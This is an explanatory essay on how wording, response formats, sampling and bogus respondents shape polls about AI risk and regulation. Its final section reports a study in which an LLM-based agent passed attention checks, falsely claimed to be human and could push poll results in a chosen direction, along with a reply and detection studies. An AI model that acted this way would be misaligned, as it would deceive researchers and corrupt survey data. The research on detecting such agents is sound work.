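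Pew reduces the problem by randomising the order of its questions. In its 2025 survey, a random half of respondents rated AI's risks before its benefits, and the other half rated the benefits first. Pew also asked some people to explain their ratings in their own words, and someone who has just typed out a reason to fear AI may find its benefits harder to recall. Randomising stops this influence from always pushing answers in one direction, though it does not remove it. Pew records each respondent's question order in the data file so that researchers can measure the effect.

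### Premises and trade-offs

A question can also suggest considerations that people then use to answer it. In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, Smith (1987) compared randomly assigned groups in a national survey. About a quarter of those asked about "welfare" said that the country spends too little on it, compared with more than 60% of those asked about "assistance to the poor". Similarly, Pew found in January 2003 that 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

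Definitions of AI also act as premises. Pew told respondents that AI learns tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, which sounds much less alarming than Monmouth's "computers that can think for themselves". In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven makes a related argument about two polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans were nearly evenly split. Pew asked about feelings and found five concerned people for every excited one. Second Raven concludes that respondents were not judging the same "AI". That cannot be the whole explanation, because the polls also measured different things, but someone could easily like a translation app and dread the technology behind it.

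Just naming AI in a question can change the answers. In March 2026, Blue Rose found that 52% of people were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year. When the question added "because of artificial intelligence", 56% were concerned. Losing a job to AI can't be more likely than losing a job for any reason. The extra words probably gave people a vivid cause to picture.

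Sponsors on several sides of the AI debate have commissioned questions whose premises describe a trade-off. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) comes from Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. *New Polling* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, which promotes public oversight to prevent catastrophes and has a sister group that lobbies for AI legislation.

| Poll | Cautious option | Other option | Result |
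|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of AI's potential risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |
| Demand Progress, 2025 | More government oversight, even if AI progress is slower | Faster AI progress, even if there is less oversight | 54% to 23% |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Help for workers who lose jobs to AI, even if it limits tech companies' profits | Incentives for tech companies so that America outcompetes the world, even if they profit while eliminating jobs | 58% to 20% |
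| AI Policy Institute, February 2026, states with competitive Senate races | Regulatory guardrails | No regulation | 81% to 6% |

The alternative a question offers seems to affect the answers most. Almost nobody chose "no regulation", but about a quarter chose "minimal regulation" when Rutgers attached a benefit to it. The sponsors' figures are otherwise close to those of Rutgers, a university with no campaign client. This suggests that partisan wording did not produce the majorities, but the evidence is weak because the questions cover different policies and populations.

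Premises that favour faster development have not reversed the result either. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026), a poll of 1,741 registered voters, found that people consistently chose regulation even if it might mean America losing its lead over China. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards even with a warning that they might slow development. Mentioning a drawback usually lowers support, as in the question about Iraq, so that figure might have been higher without the warning.

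### The dispute over Blue Rose's poll

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls Blue Rose's slides a Democratic messaging document made of leading questions and false choices. ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies. It objects most to the question that produced the 58% to 20% result, which it says assumes that workers and tech companies can gain only at each other's expense.

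The complaint is partly right. Each option has a benefit and a drawback, but limits on tech companies' profits would not noticeably hurt most respondents, while lost jobs could hurt them or people they know. A fairer version would have given the option that limits profits a drawback for the public, such as slower growth or higher prices. But ITIF's quotation makes the question look worse than it was, because its ellipsis omits the main attraction of the pro-innovation option, that America would outcompete the rest of the world.

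The published questions do not support ITIF's argument that Blue Rose also primed people with talk of a rigged economy before asking their views. The phrases ITIF objects to about a system "already rigged for the elite" come from Blue Rose's commentary. Blue Rose did ask whether America is rigged for the elite or mostly fair, and 64% chose "rigged", but that question did not mention AI and came from a December 2025 survey, while the AI questions date from January and March 2026. The stronger criticism is that Blue Rose combines the two results to claim that voters see AI as part of a rigged system, which it never directly asked them about.

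ITIF and Blue Rose both select their numbers. ITIF says Blue Rose buried its most balanced finding, that 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic, and led with the 69% who thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. But Blue Rose put both findings on one slide, under a heading that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". That slide also includes the 18% to 39% result, which ITIF leaves out.

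ITIF's criticism of the last slide is stronger. The slide reproduces a political advertisement which says that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. Blue Rose reports that, in experiments covering more than a thousand videos, populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. This is persuasion research for clients who want to win elections. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared for the campaign group America Is All In, reuses the firm's finding about a rigged country to introduce a different argument about AI.

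A sponsor's interests are a reason to check a question's wording, but they don't show that the result is wrong. Press coverage often reports results without checking the wording. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine* took the 58% to 20% result at face value, although people can favour helping displaced workers without believing that AI increases inequality. Blue Rose could resolve much of the dispute with a split-ballot experiment that shows half the respondents the original trade-off and the other half one with a cost that falls on the public.

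### Choosing between dangers

Asking people to rate worries one by one shows how common each worry is, while a forced choice shows which is stronger. CBS News used ratings and found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own. The Quinnipiac University Poll used a forced choice, and 52% picked human misuse as the greater danger, 33% picked autonomous agents, 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

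If more than half of adults worry about autonomous AI and a third call it the greater danger, then at least one adult in six worries about it without ranking it first. Quinnipiac's poll shows the same overlap. Only 27% were unconcerned about human survival or gave no answer, while 52% chose human misuse, so at least 25% were concerned about survival but more concerned about misuse. The 33% therefore doesn't measure how many people fear AI acting on its own.

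Forced-choice questions also hide how many people value both options. In an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), people rated several goals for the government separately. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation, so at least about three in ten must have rated both that highly. A question that makes these people choose between safety and progress shows little about how much they value the option they didn't choose.

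Asking people to answer in their own words, rather than choose from a list, can reverse a ranking. Schuman and Scott (1987), in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, asked one random group to name the country's most important problem. Only about 2% mentioned the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. Another group saw a list of those four problems and was invited to name a different one if they preferred, and 60% chose from the list.

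Something similar may have happened with AI. Among people who rated AI's risks as high in Pew's 2025 survey, 17% mentioned loss of control in their open-ended answers and 11% mentioned misuse, the reverse of Quinnipiac's order. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that many answers referred to the films *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which suggests that rogue machines come to mind easily. People may need prompting to think of misuse. However, Pew's coding could explain some of the difference, because 18% mentioned inaccurate information and some of them may have meant deliberate deception. The polls were also 15 months apart.

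### Probabilities of extinction

The answer options affect results even when a survey asks for a number. In *Response Scales*, Schwarz and colleagues (1985) asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When the highest option was "more than 2½ hours", 16% chose it. When the options began at "up to 2½ hours" and continued past 4½, 38% reported watching more than 2½ hours. People seem to take the range of options as a hint about what is normal and place themselves near the middle.

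Ranges could inflate estimates of extinction risk in the same way. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event chose from ranges to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer before the event was 40–60%. The question came from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which AI researchers could type any number and gave a median answer of 5%. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger and answered more than two years later, so the ranges may explain only a small part of the gap.

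Even percentages that respondents type in themselves need careful reporting. An earlier survey by Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Either figure could appear in a headline as the typical American's estimate.

The largest known format effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's tournament, in which specialists debated threats to humanity with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3%. In a follow-up covered in the institute's report, *Forecasting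 Existential Risks*, the same group saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

That follow-up changed two things. The first was the answer format. Percentages discourage very small answers, since anything under 1% needs a decimal point. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) adds that people tend to see "5%" as less likely than "1 in 20", so people may need to give a smaller number in the "1 in X" format to convey a remote danger. The second was the examples, which may have affected answers as much as the format did. One was the chance that a newborn becomes American president, 1 in 10 million, and such examples invite answers of that size. An experiment that gave some people percentages with tiny examples, and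 others odds with everyday ones, would separate the two causes. An employee of the institute said online that the size of the result had surprised the team, and that the effect was probably smaller for specialists and superforecasters, who had thought about the subject or were used to working with probabilities.

The follow-up does not show which number people believe, and many may have had no number in mind. Their estimates of AI risk relative to total extinction risk were steadier. When answering in percentages, the graduates put the chance of extinction at 5% from any cause and 2% from AI, so the AI figure was 40% of the total. When answering in odds, they put the chances at 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, so the AI figure was half the total.

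## Whether people have settled opinions about AI risk

Changing a few words in a question can change a person's answer only if the answer was not firm. Large wording effects may therefore mean that many people have no opinion about AI risk until a pollster asks, and then form one from whatever comes to mind. Most of the evidence for this comes from older surveys on other political topics, but one organisation interviewed the same people about AI twice in 2026, which allows a partial check.

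### Answers that change between interviews

The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times between 1956 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

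Converse found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If their views had drifted gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor, so ordinary changes of mind could not explain the pattern. He concluded that the public consisted mostly of two groups, one with fixed opinions and one whose answers were random. Survey researchers call these random answers nonattitudes.

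If a share *s* of the public has fixed opinions and everyone else picks one of two sides at random, then:

share on the same side twice = s + (1 − s) / 2

A result of 13 in 20, or 65%, implies that *s* is 30%. The other 70% are guessing, and half of them land on the same side again by luck. Even with a third interview, a quarter of the guessers, or 17.5% of the public, would take the same side every time and look like people with settled opinions.

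The two-group model fitted almost perfectly on only one question, whether government or private companies should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse judged that fewer than 20% of the electorate had real opinions about it. The model fitted the other questions less well, and he suggested that a small third group had genuinely changed their minds. Answers were most stable on subjects close to people's lives, such as jobs, and less stable on foreign policy. AI escaping human control is remote from most people's experience, so people are likely to have nonattitudes about it.

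Other political scientists, including Christopher Achen, replied that people do have stable attitudes and that vague questions record them badly. Somebody mildly in favour of a policy may answer either way depending on how they read the question that day. This account also predicts that the 1956 answers will be as good a guide as the 1958 ones, so the pattern fits both explanations. But Converse also found that people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers on it. The same questions worked well for people who cared about the subject, so vague wording could not be the whole problem.

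### Averaging whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, looked at Americans interviewed twice in 1980, six months apart. Only about half gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance. On relations with Russia, 13% switched sides. Zaller and Feldman argued that most of these people had several conflicting ideas, rather than none or a single hidden attitude, and did not think of them all at once.

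Their model starts with "considerations", which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue. Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, only a few come to mind, partly by chance and partly because the news or an earlier question has brought them up. The person averages these and picks the answer option that best matches the result.

Suppose a woman has six considerations about whether AI will do more good or more harm. A chatbot helped her appeal to her insurer, her phone translates for her mother, and AI may find new drugs. But a friend lost design work to an image generator, a scammer cloned a neighbour's voice, and she has heard that AI could escape human control. Each favourable consideration counts as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1, and her answer depends on the average of the three that come to mind when she is asked. On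 Monday she thinks of the insurer, the drugs and the scam. The average is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or +1/3, so she answers "more good". On Thursday a news report about layoffs reminds her of her friend, and she also thinks of the scam and the drugs. The average is −1/3, so she answers "more harm". She learned nothing new about AI between the interviews, and she didn't guess in either.

If all six considerations come to mind equally easily, she is as likely to give one answer as the other. But suppose the previous question is about job losses, so that she is certain to think of her friend as one of the three considerations. The other two can be any of ten pairs, and she answers "more good" only if both are favourable, which is true of three pairs. Her chance of giving that answer therefore falls from 50% to 30%. The model explains question-order effects as well as instability, whereas Converse's theory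 that people guess at random explains only instability.

Many people find arguments on both sides of AI policy convincing. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey, asked 1,202 adults to rate arguments about requiring AI systems to pass tests before release. The first argument in favour was convincing to 83% and the first argument against to 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. Some of that overlap may be acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey presents.

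The model probably describes committed people poorly. In a later paper, Zaller accepted that it overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape, and gave a role to what Converse called issue publics, the small groups who care about a particular subject. AI probably has an issue public too, since 6% of voters in The Argument's poll ranked AI among their top two issues.

### "Don't know" options

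Pollsters can reduce guessing by letting people say they have no opinion. When Pew Research Center (2026) offered this option in February, 13% were not sure how AI would affect society over the next 20 years, and 19% were not sure how it would affect them personally. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 10% were unsure about AI's effect on medical research and 30% about its effect on competition between the United States and China. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 23% were unsure about its overall impact on the country, compared with 5% of heavy users. These differences make sense if people choose "not sure" when they know little.

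Leaving out a "don't know" option can distort results, especially for minority beliefs. Suppose 10% of the public thinks that AI will probably cause human extinction, 70% thinks it won't, and 20% has no idea. If the question offers only "likely" and "unlikely", and the people with no idea guess evenly between them, the poll will report that 20% think extinction is likely, though half of those people were guessing.

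Krosnick objects that a "no opinion" option also lets people avoid thinking. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People were more likely to choose "no opinion" if they had less education, answered privately instead of aloud, put in little effort, or had reached the later questions. If the option mainly filtered out people without opinions, answers should have been less consistent over time without it, but they were not. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering "no opinion" may hide some real opinions.

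*Estimating public opinion from surveys*, a 2024 paper, notes that this has become conventional wisdom. It accepts that some people use the option to save effort, but points out that the evidence comes from face-to-face and telephone interviews held around 1990. Most AI polls are online, where everyone answers privately. If Krosnick's finding about privacy still holds, the option may attract even more people in these polls who could have answered.

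Pollsters also can't assume that everyone who picks "don't know" lacks an opinion. *Scale sensitive response behavior* lists other reasons for the choice, including having mixed feelings when the question has no middle answer, not understanding the question and being unsure what the points on a scale mean. Pew's 13% is easier to interpret because its question also gave people with mixed feelings a middle answer, "equally positive and negative", which 31% of respondents chose.

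### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

Even a firm opinion can produce unstable results if the word "AI" means different things to different people. GovAI tested this in its 2018 survey by randomly giving each respondent one of four terms ("artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asking which of ten applications used that technology. For nine of the ten, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots, the answers depended on the term. The exception was social robots that interact with people. People can evidently tell the terms apart and still answer a very general question the same way whichever term it uses, as they did in GovAI's experiment on careful management.

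Pew asked a more direct question in February 2026, when it had 5,119 adults type in the first kind of AI that came to mind. Only one earlier question was about AI, on how much people had heard of it, so respondents had few hints (Pew Research Center, 2026). The most common answer was chatbots (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and language models (6%). Another 4% gave a negative view of AI instead of a type. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and are the subject of many worries about autonomy.

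Pew had not previously asked people what they think AI is, so there is no trend, but their picture of it has probably changed as they have heard more about it. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. Polls from those two years may therefore have measured opinions of different things, even with identical wording.

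On October 30, 2025, Second Raven asked 500 American adults whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about when they answered. Most had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time, and this group was overwhelmingly favourable. The other 36% had considered effects on society, at least in part, and were slightly unfavourable. Second Raven concluded that what people were thinking about had entirely determined their answers.

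That conclusion is too strong, because Second Raven did not assign people to the groups at random. The interview came after the rating, so people who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses or surveillance to justify their rating. Pew's February survey asked the same people about both society and themselves, so differences between groups of people can't explain the gap there.

| Survey | What respondents judged or had in mind | Favourable | Unfavourable |
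|---|---|---|---|
| Second Raven | Benefits and drawbacks, thinking only of individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Second Raven | Benefits and drawbacks, thinking at least partly of society | 31% | 39% |
| Pew Research Center | AI's impact on them personally over 20 years | 23% | 31% |
| Pew Research Center | AI's impact on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% |

People thinking about society gave more negative answers in both surveys. But the balance of favourable over unfavourable answers differs by 60 points between Second Raven's groups and by only 16 points between Pew's two questions. The surveys asked different things, and Pew's respondents answered about society first, which may have influenced their later answers about themselves. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of Second Raven's gap came from differences between the people in each group.

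Second Raven also didn't reproduce the result it set out to explain. In an Ipsos poll, 42% had agreed and 41% had disagreed. When Second Raven repeated the question, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. With samples of this kind, a 21-point drop in disagreement is too large to be due to chance. Differences in the respondents or the answer options might explain it, but Second Raven treats its result as familiar and does not discuss the drop.

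### Extinction with and without a prompt

People rarely bring up human extinction unless a pollster asks about it. Pew's list of the first things that came to mind has no category for it, although some of the answers about robots and science fiction may have involved it. Second Raven reports that people in its interviews worried about jobs, privacy, who benefits from AI, and misinformation. When Quinnipiac asked about the threat to human survival, 73% were concerned.

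In Zaller's terms, a question about extinction puts that consideration in everyone's mind. The 73% is then a fair measure of how many people find the idea troubling once they think about it, but a poor measure of how often they think about it. The unprompted answers are limited too, because Pew asked for a type of AI and Second Raven asked about products and services, which gave people little reason to mention the end of humanity.

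Prompting also affects the reasons people give for rejecting the danger. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of American adults agreed and 26% disagreed. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023) asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes.

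| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it lacks feelings | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was largely to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics. Many people wrote that AI was less serious than these, but some of them still thought it dangerous and might have agreed without the comparison. Fewer than a quarter of those who disagreed said it was because AI would not cause extinction, although others may have believed this without writing it. The belief that AI is not a threat yet also depends on when people are asked. One respondent mentioned that Siri couldn't reliably take dictation,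 which is a less persuasive reason now than it was in 2023.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people often make up reasons for a reaction they already had, so these explanations may not be the real causes of their answers. The 342 respondents also came from the opt-in panel Prolific and the results were unweighted, so the percentages may not hold for everyone who disagrees.

### Stable averages

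A poll can give stable results even when many respondents change their answers. Suppose a thousand people each have two considerations in favour of AI and four against, and each time they are asked, they think of three at random and answer with the majority. Each of them would answer "more harm" 80% of the time. If they were interviewed twice, about 32% would give different answers (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), but the poll would show about 80% for "more harm" both times because the changes in each direction would roughly cancel out.

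In Annenberg's survey, individuals' answers changed more than the overall results. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 would mean that the first answer was no guide to the second.

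A correlation of 0.64 makes it unlikely that most people answer at random. In Converse's two-group model, the correlation equals the share of people with fixed opinions, so about two-thirds of the public would have them. That is a generous estimate, since the interviews were about four months apart instead of two years, and the calculation covers only 1,089 people, presumably because it omits those who were unsure. A better benchmark is Annenberg's question about how often people had used AI in the past month, which concerns behaviour and had a correlation of 0.66. Answers about AI's impact on the country were nearly as consistent as answers about people's own habits.

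In the same survey, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and it rose by a similar amount among people interviewed both times. Random answering could not have produced this change, because people who were guessing would have moved equally in both directions.

Stable averages can seem like stronger evidence that people have opinions than they are. Suppose 30% of the public has firm views, with four in five of them worried, and the other 70% choose between two answers at random. Every poll would find about 59% worried, but most of those answers would be guesses. Averaging also cancels out only the influences that differ from person to person. A question that mentions job losses pushes everybody's answer the same way. This is why one organisation's results can hold steady for years while two organisations with different questions disagree every year.

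### Surveys that inform people first

Another way to deal with unsettled opinions is to inform people before asking them. In the University of Maryland survey, respondents read a briefing on AI and rated arguments for and against each proposal before giving their view. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the text. If support for regulation depended on people not having heard the case against it, support should have fallen sharply in this survey.

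The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives results for six proposals, with comparisons to a similar survey from March 2024.

| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests before AI makes decisions that affect people's lives | 81% | 79% |
| Government audits of such systems already in use | 77% | 78% |
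| Disclosure of training data to the government on request | 72% | 74% |
| Labels on publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 80% |
| A ban on deepfakes in political advertisements | 84% | 80% |
| A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% |

Majorities backed all six even though most respondents had also found the opposing arguments convincing. Support for five of them changed by four points or less in about 17 months. Support for the treaty fell seven points, which may be a real decline, although the samples came from opt-in panels.

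The support is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. Before saying whether they favoured or opposed each proposal, people rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". For testing before release, 70% gave a rating above 5 but 79% then said they were in favour, so at least 9% favoured a proposal they had rated as just tolerable or worse. Almost everyone chose either "favour" or "oppose".

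Some features of the survey may have raised support. Before presenting any proposal, the briefing described harms that AI had already caused, and in the section on testing, each argument in favour came before the reply to it. The results show that large majorities can still support a proposal after hearing the arguments against it. But the Program for Public Consultation had no comparison group that answered without the briefing, so the results can't show how much the information changed anyone's mind. None of the six proposals was about human extinction, the subject on which people are most likely to be forming an opinion for the first time.

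## Who answers the survey

Monmouth University and Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question about an FDA-style agency and got results 15 points apart. Wording does not explain the gap, and random guessing by people without opinions should mostly cancel out in samples of that size. Another explanation is that different kinds of people answered. Rethink Priorities recruited from Prolific, an opt-in panel. If recruitment affects results, a poll of volunteers will disagree with a poll of randomly contacted people even when the wording is identical. The evidence for this is strong on subjects where researchers can check answers against official records, but less direct for opinions about AI.

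### How pollsters find people

Quinnipiac's telephone pollsters dial randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, according to Roser, so nearly every adult with a phone could get a call. The method is expensive because interviewers make many calls for each completed interview, and fewer people now pick up. The response rate to Pew's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018.

Probability panels spread the cost of recruitment over many surveys. In the United States they usually recruit from the Postal Service's nearly complete list of residential addresses, and members answer mostly online. Suppose 10% of the people invited join, 60% of those are still members when a survey begins, and 80% of those members complete it. The overall response rate is then 4.8%, no better than that of a telephone poll. But nobody can join without an invitation, and the organisation can use what it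 learns about its members to correct for imbalances in the panel. Pew weights its panel on religion and volunteering as well as the usual traits, and retires some members from groups that the panel over-represents.

Opt-in companies recruit through advertisements, social media and websites that offer rewards. This is the cheapest method, but it has no true response rate because the company has no list of people it tried to reach. Companies often set quotas, which limit how many people they accept from each age, race or education group.

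In 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, each with about 5,000 adults. It weighted all six samples the same way and compared the results with official figures on 28 subjects, including health, work and voting. Pew published the findings in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

| Measure | Probability panels | Opt-in samples |
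|---|---|---|
| Average error, all adults | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Average error, adults under 30 | 3.6 points | 11.2 points |
| Average error, Hispanic adults | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions | 1–2% | 8% |
| Error in turnout at the 2020 election | 8 or 9 points too high | Two within 1 point, one 3 points too high |

With the same weighting, the opt-in samples had about twice the error of the probability panels. The panels did worse only on turnout, probably because people who accept an invitation to join one are unusually interested in public life. They may also follow AI news more closely, in which case even good panels would overstate how much the public has heard about AI.

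### Bogus respondents

Much of the error in opt-in samples comes from bogus respondents, who make little effort to answer truthfully and usually take part for the money. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. It counted an interview as bogus if the person took the survey more than once, reported living abroad, repeatedly gave irrelevant written answers or approved of everything. Bogus interviews made up 4–7% of those from opt-in sources and 1% of those from panels that recruited by address.

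Bogus respondents mostly give positive answers, so a larger sample doesn't cancel out their influence. In Kennedy and colleagues' data, 78% of them approved of Donald Trump as president and 84% approved of Obamacare. Including them raised the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction by two points in the opt-in panels and by four on a website where people do small paid tasks. Two common safeguards missed most of them. About 84% passed an attention check that told them which answer to choose, and 87% passed a check for answering too fast.

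The effect can be much larger for a rare belief in a small group. In December 2023, an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that Pew repeated the question word for word on its probability panel a month later and found 3%. The opt-in poll also found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion, compared with 23% in Pew's. In a separate opt-in survey by Pew, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

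The formula for acquiescence gives the share of bogus respondents needed to produce the Holocaust result. If 3% of sincere young adults and all bogus respondents agree, about 18% of a sample that is 15% bogus will agree. In Pew's 2021 study, 15% of the under-30s in opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of the 16 questions. Bogus respondents at that rate could account for nearly all of the gap between 3% and 20%. Weighting can increase the error, because a pollster with too few young people in the sample gives extra weight to everyone who claims to be young.

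Bogus respondents would inflate rare beliefs about AI in the same way. They could also make the public look keener both on AI and on regulating it, by saying yes to both. Rethink Priorities' respondents were keener on both than Monmouth's. But explaining the difference this way would take an implausible number of bogus respondents. If real support for the agency were 55% and 7% of the sample automatically said yes, the poll would show 58%. For the poll to show 70%, a third of the sample would have to be bogus.

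### Meng's identity

Honest respondents can also give a misleading result if people with one opinion are more likely to take part. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average, random or not, is the product of three terms:

sample average − population average = ρ × √( (1 − f) / f ) × σ

The first term, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between holding the opinion and being in the sample. It is zero if people with and without the opinion are equally likely to take part, and positive if those who hold it are more likely to. In the second term, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, so the term shrinks as f grows and reaches zero when everyone answers. The third term, σ, is the standard deviation of the opinion in the population, which measures how much people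 differ. For a yes-or-no answer, it is largest, at 0.5, when the population is evenly split.

The identity needs no statistical assumptions because it only rewrites the error. The difference between the two averages equals the covariance between taking part and holding the opinion, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of taking part is √(f × (1 − f)). Dividing this standard deviation by f gives the second term, √((1 − f) / f).

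Suppose five out of ten people are worried about AI, and three of the worried people and one of the others answer a poll. The poll shows 75% worried when the true figure is 50%. The response rate f is 0.4, so the second term is √(0.6 / 0.4), or 1.22. The correlation between answering and being worried is 0.41 and the standard deviation of worry is 0.5, so the error is 0.41 × 1.22 × 0.5, or 0.25.

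In a national poll of 1,000 people from about 260 million American adults, a correlation of only 0.0002 between being worried and taking part is enough to cause a 5-point error on an evenly split question. This correlation arises if worried people are about 22% more likely to take part than unworried people, a difference that pollsters could easily miss.

The effective sample size shows the effect of such a bias by giving the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. For an evenly split question, the chance variance of 1,000 answers is 0.25 / 1,000, or 0.00025. A bias of 5 points adds 0.05², or 0.0025, for a total of 0.00275. A random sample of about 91 people (0.25 / 0.00275) would have the same error. An opt-in poll of 10,000 with the same bias is as accurate as a random sample of 99, and no number of respondents could raise that figure above 100.

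Correlations of this size occur in election surveys. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large 2016 survey. With a correlation that size, the answers of 2.3 million people would have been about as accurate as those of a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis with the 60,000 people in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, whom YouGov had matched to a random set of adults on traits such as gender and race. Before weighting, the survey still underestimated Trump's share of the vote, with a typical error of 11 to 13 points per state. Weighting removed most of that error, but the weights used the election result.

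Pollsters have no such result for AI, so they can't calculate the correlation for worry about extinction. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) could calculate it for COVID-19 vaccination only because official counts gave the true figure. *Big data, big problems* (2021) points out that the identity does not directly apply when people misreport, so bogus respondents are a separate source of error.

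### AI programs that take surveys

AI programs can now produce survey answers that look human. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program built on OpenAI's o4-mini model that gave itself an age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers and made plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When told to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. Westwood also showed that such a program could follow instructions to push a poll's result in a chosen direction.

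In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a commercial panel undetected. Companies such as Prolific track accounts, devices and behaviour over time, and Westwood did not test whether his program could evade this tracking. They also distinguish programs that complete surveys from people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer. Two of the five critics have worked for or advised Prolific, but the objection is valid regardless. Later studies have measured different things.

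| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's study, reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* | Surveys that Prolific's own detector flagged as the work of a program | Under 1% at 12 companies, about 16% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Respondents who failed at least one of five tests for AI | 6% on Prolific, 41% on Mechanical Turk, 2.4% among people tested in person |
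| Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Answers that showed signs of a chatbot's help | Under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on Mechanical Turk |
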